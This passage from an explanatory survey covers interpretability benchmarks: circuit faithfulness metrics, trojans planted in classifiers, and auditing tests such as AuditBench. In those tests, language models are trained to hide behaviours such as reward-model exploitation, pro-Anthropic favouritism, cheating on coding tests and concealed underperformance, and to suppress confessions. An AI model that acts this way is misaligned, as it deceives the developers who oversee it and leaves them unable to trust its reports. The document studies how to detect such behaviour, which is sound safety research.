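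They began by editing the known circuits, swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit for other parts of the network. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts and used another 100 to measure how often its answers matched the full model's. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness matched the full model less often. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the *InterpBench* network. When the replacement signals were zeros, the rate reached 70% in two of the networks.

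Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs when the replacement signals again come from other prompts.

| Method | Language models | *InterpBench* |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 7.2 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 8.4 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2 | 16.2 |

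Even when a method finds a good circuit, the faithfulness score can therefore rank a worse one higher. Among the 4,787 misranked pairs of edited circuits from *InterpBench*, the typical loss was only about half a percentage point of matching answers, but in 1,138 pairs it was at least five points.

The researchers suspected that the replacement signals caused the misrankings, because they give the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive. The tiny true-or-false network had the same problem, since no real input makes h₁ equal 0.45 and h₂ equal 0.5 at once. To test their suspicion, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. Some success was likely, because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and the largest attempts restored about 80% of the groups of connections. But restoring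 about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 cases, and these corrections also held on new prompts, which is stronger evidence.

The study doesn't show how often the wrong mechanism gets a higher faithfulness score, because its "better" circuit is the one that matches more answers, not the one closer to the planted algorithm. These can be different circuits. In one *InterpBench* network, the planted circuit matched 97.8% of the full model's answers, while the circuits found by EAP-IG matched 100% on average. A more direct test would compare faithfulness with precision and recall on the planted connections. Researchers would have to prepare the list of correct connections carefully, because Geng and colleagues found that the benchmark's list can omit some that the circuit's components use.

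## Training models with a known hidden behaviour

Nobody can write flattery or deception as a short program and compile it into a network, but researchers can train a model to flatter or deceive. They can then test whether an interpretability tool helps an auditor who doesn't know about the training to discover the behaviour. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers fine-tune a model until it has the behaviour.
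2. They confirm that the behaviour appears where it should and is rare elsewhere.
3. They question the model. If it simply admits the behaviour, they train it to stop, since otherwise one question would do as well as any tool.
4. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, investigate the model, some with the tool and some without it.
5. A judge compares each auditor's guess with the planted behaviour, and the researchers compare the success rates with and without the tool.

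Researchers who train a hidden behaviour into a model know what the behaviour is, but not how the network produces it. Suppose they train a model to praise bad business plans, and a tool reports that a politeness feature at layer 40 produces the praise. They can confirm that the model praises bad plans, but they can't check the claim about layer 40 against a known answer.

### Trojans in image classifiers

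A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever it receives a certain trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a small fraction of its training images. The classifier answered "bullfrog" when a smiley emoji was pasted anywhere in a picture. Other triggers were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, or ordinary objects, such as a fork.

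The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector at highlighting the trigger. The test was also easier than a real search, because someone looking for an unknown trigger is unlikely to have an image that contains it.

Feature synthesis tools don't need such a picture. They construct images that push the network towards a chosen answer, such as "bullfrog", and the trigger may appear in those images. Casper and colleagues showed images from nine such tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any single tool. They did best with images from all nine tools together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

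No tool reliably revealed the style triggers, even though they worked on 82% to 100% of images, compared with only 31% for the fork trigger. A strongly learned behaviour can therefore still be hard to find.

Casper and colleagues warn that real bugs may be harder to find than trojans, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier. Someone who sees a blurry yellow disc may pick the emoji from a list of eight even if they couldn't have named it without the list.

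### The 2025 auditing game

In a more open test, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores the language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

According to *The Model Organism Lottery*, successful teams found clues by inspecting SAE features, one of several techniques in the game. The organisers also introduced user sampling, a way to get information without looking inside the model. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

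Four teams with several techniques each are too few to measure what any one technique added, and the same people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel with the same tools and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

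### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single model organism is also a weak test, because a tool may happen to work well on that one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

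The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had behaved this way, then gave these models a standing instruction saying that they were PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when questioned, so the researchers used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, then rewrote the answers to remove them. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions and made the models harder to interrogate. The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing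 confessions. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and a language model counts the audit as a success if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent has either ordinary chat alone or chat plus one of 12 tools. With 16 audits of each model, each of the 13 configurations gets 896 audits. These are some of the average success rates:

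| Tool added to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0 |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, one input at a time | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In the batch versions of these tools, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the responses. Steering towards honesty changes the model's activations by adding a direction associated with honest answers. The other four white-box tools are another kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in plain English.

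White-box tools helped with one group of models, those trained on documents and then with SFT, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They changed the rate by less than one percentage point for models trained on transcripts and with SFT, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points for the two groups trained with KTO.

The best black-box tool, text completion in batches, also gets much of its score from the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those with SFT and 82.6% of those with KTO. Its overall average is 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of the transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may simply write more of them when asked to continue a text. If so, the result would be much less useful to auditors of models that weren't trained this way.

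Individual cases show what a tool can add. One model criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling in batches. The SAE features pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. In another case, user sampling was the tool that exposed favouritism towards Anthropic. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them.

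Part of the batch tools' lead over the white-box tools may come from the unequal budgets that Zhong and colleagues criticised in *Pando*. The batch tools' outputs don't count towards the agent's token limit, while the logit lens, activation oracles and SAEs only give results for the same 50 prompts.

The scoring also has a loophole. An agent that knew the published list of 14 behaviours could name any ten every time and succeed on 10/14, or 71%, of the models without investigating. Haiku evidently didn't do this, but later agents might have the list in their training data. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses don't lower the score, so a tool isn't penalised for raising false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor gets no credit for finding a real quirk left over from Llama's original training.

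### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

To save resources while developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's outputs and immediately made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge was told the planted behaviour and decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three likely causes.

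First, the agent often ignored a tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion one input at a time, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions reduced this problem by choosing varied inputs for the agent.

Noise was another cause. Honesty steering often made models output confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Petri's reports had a similar effect. After reading them, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those audits it tested ideas taken from the reports, such as a desire for self-preservation. The reports helped with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 audits with the reports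 and 17 without them. But it found a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 audits with the reports, down from 60 without them.

Finally, the agent sometimes had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE's output included features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A judge who knows about the cheating can easily see that these features are relevant, but the agent has to come up with cheating as one of the many things they might mean.

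The standalone score and the agent's score therefore measure different things. A tool with a high standalone score and a low agent score needs a better interface or a better auditor. Bricken and colleagues showed how much the auditor can matter when they reached 42% with parallel agents. If both scores are low, the tool probably isn't finding the evidence. Benchmarks should report both scores and repeat the agent's score when a stronger agent becomes available, because a tool's ranking may change.

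### The same behaviour, trained differently

Results from AuditBench's four groups of models suggested that the training method affects which tools work, but the groups also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) controlled for this difference in strength, using 61 model organisms built from two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about one billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing military matters.

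The researchers used seven methods to train quirks into models. For six, they fine-tuned finished models on transcripts, on documents, or on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated text mixed in. For the seventh, they changed the data in OLMo's original DPO stage so that the model learned its quirk along with everything else, as it might in real development. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within six percentage points of the seventh method's version.

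They also made 96 students by distillation, usually from one of these models, with student and teacher built on different base models. The table shows how often an activation oracle led an investigator to the right quirk.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1 |
| Direct training, within the DPO stage | 10.8 |
| From a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9 |
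| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7 |
| From a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6 |

So the same tool could look fairly good or almost useless on models with equally strong quirks. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that tools can detect. A student learns only from its teacher's answers, so it acquires the quirk without these traces.

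The ranking of training methods by how hard they made quirks to find changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model, so benchmark designers cannot rely on a single hard method. Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier work had recommended for making quirks harder to find, lowered the activation oracle's success in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing only the source of the training data also changed the results. Reordering the same training examples had little effect, so these differences are unlikely to be chance variation between training runs.

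The strongest results also generally required comparing the model organism with the model it came from. An auditor of a new frontier model may not have an earlier version that lacks the suspicious behaviour.

Results from small models with harmless quirks may not hold for large models with harmful behaviours. Still, the study weakens any conclusion drawn from model organisms built in only one way. AuditBench has 56 models but only four training recipes, so adding a fifth recipe could change a tool's average score a lot. For a benchmark designer with a fixed budget, adding recipes is probably more useful than training more behaviours with the existing ones.

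### Checking the rest of the model

Fine-tuning may also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, published in October 2026, propose checking three things:

- The behaviour should appear with its trigger and not without it.
- The model should keep its general abilities, such as its score on the MMLU exam and the quality of its conversation.
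- Its outputs and activations should look natural. A judge shouldn't be able to tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and the average difference between the two models' activations shouldn't reveal the planted behaviour.

They applied these checks to 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando*. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, these models scored 85.7% for conversation quality and 46.7% for the naturalness of their written reasoning. The researchers then used DPO to retrain models to follow the same decision rules, which repaired much of the damage. Models that recovered more of their general abilities tended to become easier to study with the logit lens, one of nine tools in the test. The logit lens's poor result in the original *Pando* benchmark may therefore have come partly from damaged models.

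The same tool gave a similar result on 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. It tended to do better on models with higher MMLU scores (rank correlation 0.76) and better conversation quality (0.61). Training a hidden behaviour into a model can make interpretability easier by leaving traces of unnatural training data, but it can also make interpretability harder by damaging the model, and a benchmark score may include both effects.

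To test a more realistic failure, Wang and colleagues trained medical biases into Llama 3.1 8B. Some models tended to recommend low doses for Asian patients, some to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI agent then audited the 163 models that had learned the bias. One of the tools tested was the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences in format between layers. Among the models biased by race, it revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.49). Among those biased by gender, it revealed less in the ones that kept more of their conversation quality (−0.40). Natural model organisms are therefore a fairer test, but not predictably easier or harder.

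How often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning correlated more strongly (0.79) with the agent's performance without white-box tools. The elicitation confounder is hard to avoid even in models not trained to explain themselves.

Wang and colleagues also found a simple way to repair model organisms, by mixing their weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ the fine-tuned one, and q the share of the fine-tuning to keep. In a model biased by age, the bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as without mixing, but at q = 0.6 it had become too weak to use. As q fell, medical accuracy recovered, from 0.82 towards 0.97 on a scale where the original scores 1. The right mixture depends on the model, so researchers have to repeat the behaviour check after mixing.

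All these links between validity checks and tool scores are correlations. The researchers didn't show that repairing a model makes a tool work better, and they warn that people could optimise for the checks without making their models more realistic.

### Training models to report on themselves

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one base model into several hundred versions with known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They trained a single adapter on all the versions to produce the right description for each, then trained it further to favour accurate reports over invented ones. The finished adapter can be attached to other models fine-tuned from the same base.

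With the adapter, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion in batches. On that figure the adapter leads by one point, or about nine of 896 audits, too few to establish a winner. Its coverage is a clearer advantage. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, all of which had been trained not to confess.

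The researchers also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from the auditing game, which had learned 52 behaviours that all served one objective. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. But it never reported the objective itself, which was to score well with the reward model, so an auditor would still have had to infer this from the pattern of behaviours.

False reports are the adapter's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the two models that hid an ability in the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, 33.0% of the answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance. So did 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models that had no such behaviour. Such a report is therefore only about twice as likely from a model that hides an ability as from one that doesn't. The details were usually wrong too. The models tended to describe passwords and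 question categories that resembled the adapter's training examples instead of the real behaviour. On the unmodified base model, many of the adapter's reports were also invented from those examples.

False alarms barely affect results on AuditBench, because the agent can check the reports and make ten guesses. They would matter much more to a developer screening many ordinary models. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that looks for trojans by reading a network's weights. The model detects 94% of networks with a trojan but also flags 20% of clean ones. If one network in 100 had a trojan, a search of 10,000 networks would produce 94 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct.

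It is also unclear how well adapters work on kinds of training they haven't learned from. In a version for the smaller Qwen3 14B, training on five categories of behaviour instead of one raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, but adding more categories didn't help further. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) created extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. This raised the rate on AuditBench's Qwen models by 4.7 percentage points, to roughly 20%, but the gain was only 0.36 points on the models trained on documents and with KTO.

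Batched text completion succeeded in 82.6% of audits of the Llama models trained the same way. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things on different base models, but they suggest that a group of models can be easy for one tool and very hard for another.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

One way to find out whether a tool works outside these constructed cases is to try it on behaviours that arose in ordinary training and that someone has already found by other means. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method that tests how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They fine-tune a small, random fraction of the trainable weights on blatant examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training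 to show it openly. Their measure is

R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them.

Kane and colleagues first tested model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to distinguish five of these models from matched models without the behaviours, but training 5% of the weights distinguished the two models in every pair. The method also distinguished seven of AuditBench's Qwen models from the original Qwen. They had selected these seven because their behaviours were clearly visible before any further training, so the result may not hold for the rest.

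They then tested Qwen3.6-35B, an ordinary released model. In a large automated search, other researchers had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, in agreement with the search.

This is better evidence about real models than any score on planted behaviours, but it covers very few cases, and its ground truth is weaker. A search can prove that a behaviour exists by finding one prompt that triggers it, but it can't prove that one is absent. The method also requires an auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour and can write examples of it, whereas AuditBench's agent has to work out what to look for. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

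## Scoring an explanation by changing the network

Planted answers exist only in networks built or altered to contain them. In an ordinary network, researchers can test an explanation of a component by changing that component. If the explanation is that the component supplies some piece of information, removing the component should remove that information, and swapping in its activations from another input should make the network use the other input's information instead.

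### One sentence, three kinds of change

GPT-2 Small completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure its confidence by subtracting its raw score for the wrong name from its raw score for the right one. On sentences like this, the difference averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times (e^3.5) as probable as the wrong one.

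*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises an explanation by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023). In this explanation, the model finds the two names, detects which one is repeated, and predicts the other. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

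Ablation tests this by removing part of the network. Researchers run the model on the sentence but replace a head's output with zeros, or with its average output on similar sentences that contain three different names. The average preserves what those sentences share, such as the need for a name at the end, and removes what varies between them. If the explanation is right, ablating the four heads should shrink the difference between Mary's and John's scores. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how much of the difference remains.

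Activation patching replaces a part's activations with those from another specific input:

1. Run the model on the sentence with the two names reversed, "Then, John and Mary went to the store", and save one component's activations.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but insert the saved activations.
3. Compare the output with the normal one.

The right answer is "Mary" in both versions, but the repeated name comes second in the original and first in the reversed one. If patching a component changes the answer, that component may encode the position of the repeated name.

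For an interchange intervention, researchers also make the swap in a proposed algorithm. Here, the variable "position of the repeated name" changes from second to first. The algorithm then avoids Mary, the first name in the original sentence, and answers "John". If the patched activations represent that variable, the network should answer "John" too. When Makelov and colleagues patched all the information passing from layer 8 to layer 9 at the last word, GPT-2 switched names 54.8% of the time (the interchange accuracy). Patching a single direction trained to cause the switch raised this to 74.8%.

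### Deleting parts of the input

Researchers tested attribution methods in this way before they tested circuits. If a method ranks certain pixels as most important, deleting them should hurt the classifier more than deleting others. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that this test had a serious flaw. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour reduced accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

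The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. A bigger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. On three collections of photographs, three popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings and often did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than random.

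Hooker and colleagues checked the benchmark on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They purposely ranked the 12 useless features first and removed features in that order. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all the useless features were removed.

But after retraining, the test measures a different network from the one the attribution method explained. Suppose a bird's species can be identified in a photograph from either its beak or its feet, and the original network uses only the beak. A correct explanation highlights the beak, but a new network can learn to use the feet, so deleting the beak barely lowers its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant inputs and delete several fractions of the pixels to help detect it.

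Retraining also gives better scores to deletions that are clumped together. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a random rectangle, although neither choice uses any information about the original network. The researchers then blurred the maps produced by attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of blur. This bias toward clumped deletions may explain part of the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to delete whole objects.

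### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

Swapping in activations from a similar input avoids some of the strangeness without retraining the network. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) on such swaps. It has two tracks and four main tasks: the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Four of its five models are ordinary language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the fifth has a known circuit, like the networks in *InterpBench*. Each test input has a fixed set of other inputs to use for the swaps, and the final scoring uses a private test set.

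In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. Researchers then build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and patch everything outside each circuit with activations from the partner input. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the partner's answer, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, then f = 6/8 = 0.75.

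Mueller and colleagues plot f against circuit size and score the curve in two ways. The area under the curve is larger when circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. The scores can disagree because a circuit may outperform the full model by leaving out components that push the output away from the right answer. A circuit with f = 1.3, for example, improves the first score but worsens the second.

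The table shows the distance from the full model for some of the methods and a score for how well each ranked the connections of the known circuit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, colours | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
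| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG over inputs did best overall on the benchmark. Patching each connection in turn measures exactly the effects that EAP and EAP-IG estimate, but it did much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures connections one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect from the sum of the separate removals.

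The last column is a reason not to rely on faithfulness alone. EAP-IG over inputs, which did best overall, ranked the known circuit's connections slightly less well than plain EAP did. Results from one network aren't conclusive, but Geng and colleagues found similar mismatches when they compared faithfulness with matching answers.

### Finding a variable

The other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable of an algorithm. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1 to the tens to get 42, while adding 30 + 47 requires no carry. If researchers replace the carried 1 in the first sum with the 0 from the second, the algorithm outputs 32. The method has to identify the part of the model's activations that has the same effect when swapped.

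Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the algorithm's answers to train directions in activation space until swaps along them have the predicted effects. SAEs supply ready-made features instead, and a separate training step chooses which to swap. Mueller and colleagues trained the same kind of selection on neurons, by which they mean the individual numbers in a list of activations. These are the interchange accuracies for Llama 3.1, in percent, averaged over its layers. The cities task is an extra one for this track.

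| What researchers swap | Position of the right option | A city's continent | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| All activations at that point | 46 | 53 | 35 |

DAS unsurprisingly performed best, since it builds its directions for the variable being tested. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative because both went through the same selection. The SAE features generally did no better, although SAEs are meant to find more meaningful units than neurons.

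No method found the carried 1 convincingly, and in the smaller Gemma 2 the results were at chance. The models may add without carrying, or they may represent the carried 1 in a form that these methods can't detect. The benchmark can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the algorithm is only a hypothesis about what the model does.

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Some combined the rankings of several existing methods. On the name task in GPT-2, one such combination reached an area under the faithfulness curve of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG over inputs and 2.30 for patching each connection. Another team improved its results by discarding connections that helped on some samples of the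 data and hurt on others. No method ranked first on both scores, and several teams tested only a few of the models. The organisers left the leaderboard open to new entries.

### The score depends on how researchers remove the rest

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovered 87% of the full model's score difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to well over 100%. Ablating at every word, not just at the positions the explanation specifies, lowered the score. Seven earlier studies of circuits had each used a different combination of such choices.

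A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate the percentages first, they are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. They also found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some single sentences, so a good average can hide many cases in which the circuit and the model behave differently.

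The method of removing connections can change which ones belong to the circuit, as well as the score. In the compiled network that calculates the fraction of x's in a text, one connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every text, so swapping in the value from another text changes nothing, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under swaps. An earlier comparison tested three discovery methods that use swaps against an answer key based on zero ablation, and none got a perfect score. All three got perfect scores when the key was based on swaps and two of the methods were adapted to rank connections.

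Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. In the name task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names. MIB fixes the partner inputs so that comparisons between methods are consistent. But this also favours methods that use the same kind of swap, and Mueller and colleagues found that these produced better circuits than methods using mean ablation.

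### When a patch activates an unused pathway

Swapping only part of a component's activations can produce an effect that the component doesn't have in normal use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three internal activations,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

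Suppose we run the network on 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and patch from a run on 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). We patch the direction that raises h₁ and h₂ equally. This changes the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1, its value in the first run, to 5, its value in the second. The patch therefore adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. The difference in h₁, which normally has no effect, has activated h₂, which is normally unused.

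Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Patching the layer's entire feedforward part increased the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching one trained direction within it reduced the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the portion of that direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The layer has 3,072 internal activations but outputs 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the output. The direction in the information passed between layers, which had switched names 74.8% of the time, kept most of its effect in the same test.

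In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that h₃, the one activation that carries the signal, can also fail the test. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction counts as having no effect. With that part removed, patching from 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the direction in layer 8 a failure to find any structure, because it switched the model's answer only 4.2% of the time.

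Makelov and colleagues had already argued against relying on switched answers. Several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the preference by about half is important even if it can't switch the answer alone. They conceded that the layer might really contain two signals that normally cancel out, but thought it implausible that so many layers would.

The reply shows that their test shouldn't decide the matter alone. But the contrast between −8% and 46.7% doesn't depend on that test, and it is still a reason to doubt that the layer normally supplies the position. A benchmark can check for this with little extra work by patching the whole component as well as the direction. A direction that works through an unused pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants to control the model.

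### When several explanations fit

Several different explanations can also pass the same intervention test, as in the tiny XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues compare this to statistics, where a model is identifiable only if the data allow only one set of parameter values. Researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network well enough. Those who want the one true mechanism need stricter criteria, or several kinds of test that an explanation must pass together.

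The number of explanations that fit also depends on how freely researchers may translate between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can match any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. For example, if the activations still identify the input, a powerful enough translation could work out the carried 1 by itself, even if the network never does. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, because they hypothesize that networks represent features as directions. Sutter and colleagues object that the definition of a match doesn't require this restriction, and that without it researchers have no principled way to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

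This is already a practical problem for the leaderboard. In the variable track of the 2025 competition, one team added non-linear steps to the training of DAS and raised its average score for a city's continent from 75% to 83% with one version and 84% with another. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. The more flexible version did about the same as the simpler one, which is weak evidence against this, since a method that learned the variable itself should gain from extra flexibility. A better check would be to test whether both versions can also match a false algorithm.

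### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can be necessary for a task without explaining anything particular about it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition and the name task, in five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units that EAP-IG or relevance patching ranked highest. The units were either large components (attention heads and whole feedforward layers) or single neurons in the feedforward layers.

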